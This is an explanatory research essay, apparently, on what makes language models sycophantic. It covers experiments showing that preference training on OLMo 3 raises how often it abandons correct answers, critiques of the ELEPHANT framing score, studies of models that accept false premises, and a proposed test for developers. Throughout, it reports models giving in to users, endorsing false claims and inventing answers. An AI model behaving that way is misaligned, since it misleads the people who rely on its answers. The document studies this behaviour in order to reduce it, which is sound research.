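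They also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies siding with the user's opinion, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from instruction training, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But the number of examples is a poor measure of influence. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 to imitate only the chosen responses, its rate of giving up correct answers rose to 21%, while training on the same responses paired with rejected ones raised it to 32%.

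### Correct labels with an unwanted effect

OLMo 3's preference labels mostly favoured responses that did not endorse false premises. Blank and colleagues used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to find pairs in which exactly one response endorsed a false premise in the user's message. The endorsing response was chosen in only 10.6% of these pairs. When the premise was true, the response that endorsed it was chosen 87.3% of the time. Yet training on this data made OLMo 3 abandon more correct answers.

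Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that generated the responses. Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference from their responses, even though hardly any of the training conversations contained a user disputing a fact. When the researchers swapped the labels so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of response models, the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

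Auditing individual comparisons wouldn't catch this. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible, but the behaviour remained. They suggest pairing models that give in to users about equally often.

The same thing could happen with human raters who label sound tasks correctly. If they prefer a stronger model's responses because they are more accurate, and that model is also more compliant, their labels could make the trained model more compliant. The experiment used DPO and six similar methods, none with a separate reward model, so the strength of the effect in ordinary RLHF is unclear.

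### Whether the framing score is sound

Cheng and colleagues' comparison and the table both rely on ELEPHANT's framing score. Cheng and colleagues tested each of their measures on 150 examples, and the AI judge matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The judge can therefore recognise responses that go along with the user, but it is harder to determine whether going along was a mistake.

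Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested this with 50 prompts from ELEPHANT. They told a model to reach a conclusion the evidence supported and to express it in five styles, such as warm, cold or direct. The framing judge marked 70% to 96% of these correct replies as accepting the user's framing, compared with 96% of replies written to flatter the user.

| Reply | Marked as accepting the framing |
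| --- | --- |
| Correct, warm | 70% |
| Correct, cold | 76% |
| Correct, direct advice | 80% |
| Correct, tentative suggestions | 84% |
| Correct, working within the user's goal | 96% |
| Flattering | 96% |

Many assumptions in a request for advice are reasonable, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a model made a mistake in 90% of its answers. Yang and colleagues also scored human answers for comparison, and people accepted the framing about 63% of the time on the advice questions and 65% on the disputes.

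The criticism has limits. The 96% score for correct replies came from a style designed to stay within the user's goal, so a high score was to be expected. In a separate test, Pulipaka and colleagues compared replies with the same warm opening and reasoning but different conclusions. The judge marked 10% of the correct replies and 88% of those that endorsed the user. The researchers don't claim that ELEPHANT fails to detect the features it looks for.

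Their prompts concerned advice, personal disputes and relationships, where correct replies often don't challenge the premise. But a good answer to the England question can't accept that England won. ELEPHANT's loaded statements are the prompts most like that question, but they are subjective too. The table is therefore fairly good evidence that preference training didn't make these three models generally more willing to go along with users, but much weaker evidence about whether it made them more willing to accept factual errors.

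### Other reasons to accept a false premise

InstructGPT's original explanation, that the training data lacked examples of false premises, has some experimental support. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) found that language models could usually tell whether a premise was true when asked about it separately, but still failed on questions that contained a false one. About 256 training examples were enough to teach them to spot such questions. The training could also make a model reject questions too readily. One trained model rejected the question of how a mouse's skin cell is similar to an amoeba, although a reader could judge its premise true or false.

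A model may also notice a false premise but not correct it because the user asked for something else. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) attributes missing corrections to routine task requests. It places false claims inside ordinary instructions and varies how firmly the user discourages comments, from "no additional commentary needed" to "state it as fact, no disclaimers". Labels could still contribute, because raters who reward responses for following instructions may train the model to leave out corrections.

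Finished models differ widely in how they handle false premises. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, 43 percentage points more than Google's Gemma and 56 more than Meta's Llama. It was willing to answer ordinary questions, declining less than 1% of 150. Gaps this large suggest that developers can reduce the problem, but comparing finished models can't show which part of training caused the gaps.

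### A test for developers

A developer with its own preference data can test the suspicion directly. Reviewers who haven't seen the raters' choices first mark the pairs in which the prompt has a false premise and both responses accept it. The developer then trains reward models on four versions of the data:

- the original data, with the raters' labels
- the data without the marked pairs
- the data without an equal number of sound pairs on similar subjects
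- the data with each marked pair replaced by a correction, labelled as better than one of the two false responses.

The third version shows whether any change comes just from having less data. If the reviewers also find sound pairs in which raters chose a falsehood over a correction, those pairs need a separate version, because they would test Sharma and colleagues' explanation rather than the effect of flawed tasks. Everything else should stay the same across versions, and the developer should train each version several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

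Each reward model then scores new sets of three responses: a plain falsehood, a lively falsehood and a correction, like A, B and C. *CREPE* is a good source of questions, with 8,466 from Reddit. Of these, 2,202 have false presuppositions and a written correction, including 751 in the test set. One question falsely presupposes that power plants store current. The developer would have to write the false responses and match the corrections to them in length, making some corrections plain and others lively. It should also add questions with true premises, each with a response that wrongly denies the premise, so that a reward model can't do well just by favouring denials.

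The main result is how often the correction scores highest. Suppose that removing the marked pairs fixes the ranking in 10% of the 751 sets and spoils it in 5%. The 5-point gain would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so it would be unlikely to be chance. With only 100 sets, the standard error would be 3.8 points and the result would be unclear.

Finally, the developer uses each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, with the same penalty for moving away from the original. Reviewers read the trained models' answers to new questions with false premises, along with the original model's answers. Without the original's answers for comparison, the developer could blame the labels for a habit that instruction training had already produced.

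| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Removing the marked pairs makes corrections score higher and the trained model accept fewer false premises, while removing sound pairs does neither | The flawed comparisons contribute to the problem |
| Removing them makes corrections score higher, but the trained model hardly changes | The flawed comparisons distort the scores, but too little to change the model's answers |
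| Removing them changes little, but replacing them with corrections helps | The data had too few examples of good corrections |
| Every trained model accepts false premises about as often as the starting model | The habit comes from earlier training, and this preference data neither adds to it nor cures it |

If the original data contain only a few marked pairs, their effect may be too small to measure. The developer can then collect raters' choices on more such pairs, add them to the training data in increasing numbers, and check whether the trained model accepts more false premises as the number grows.
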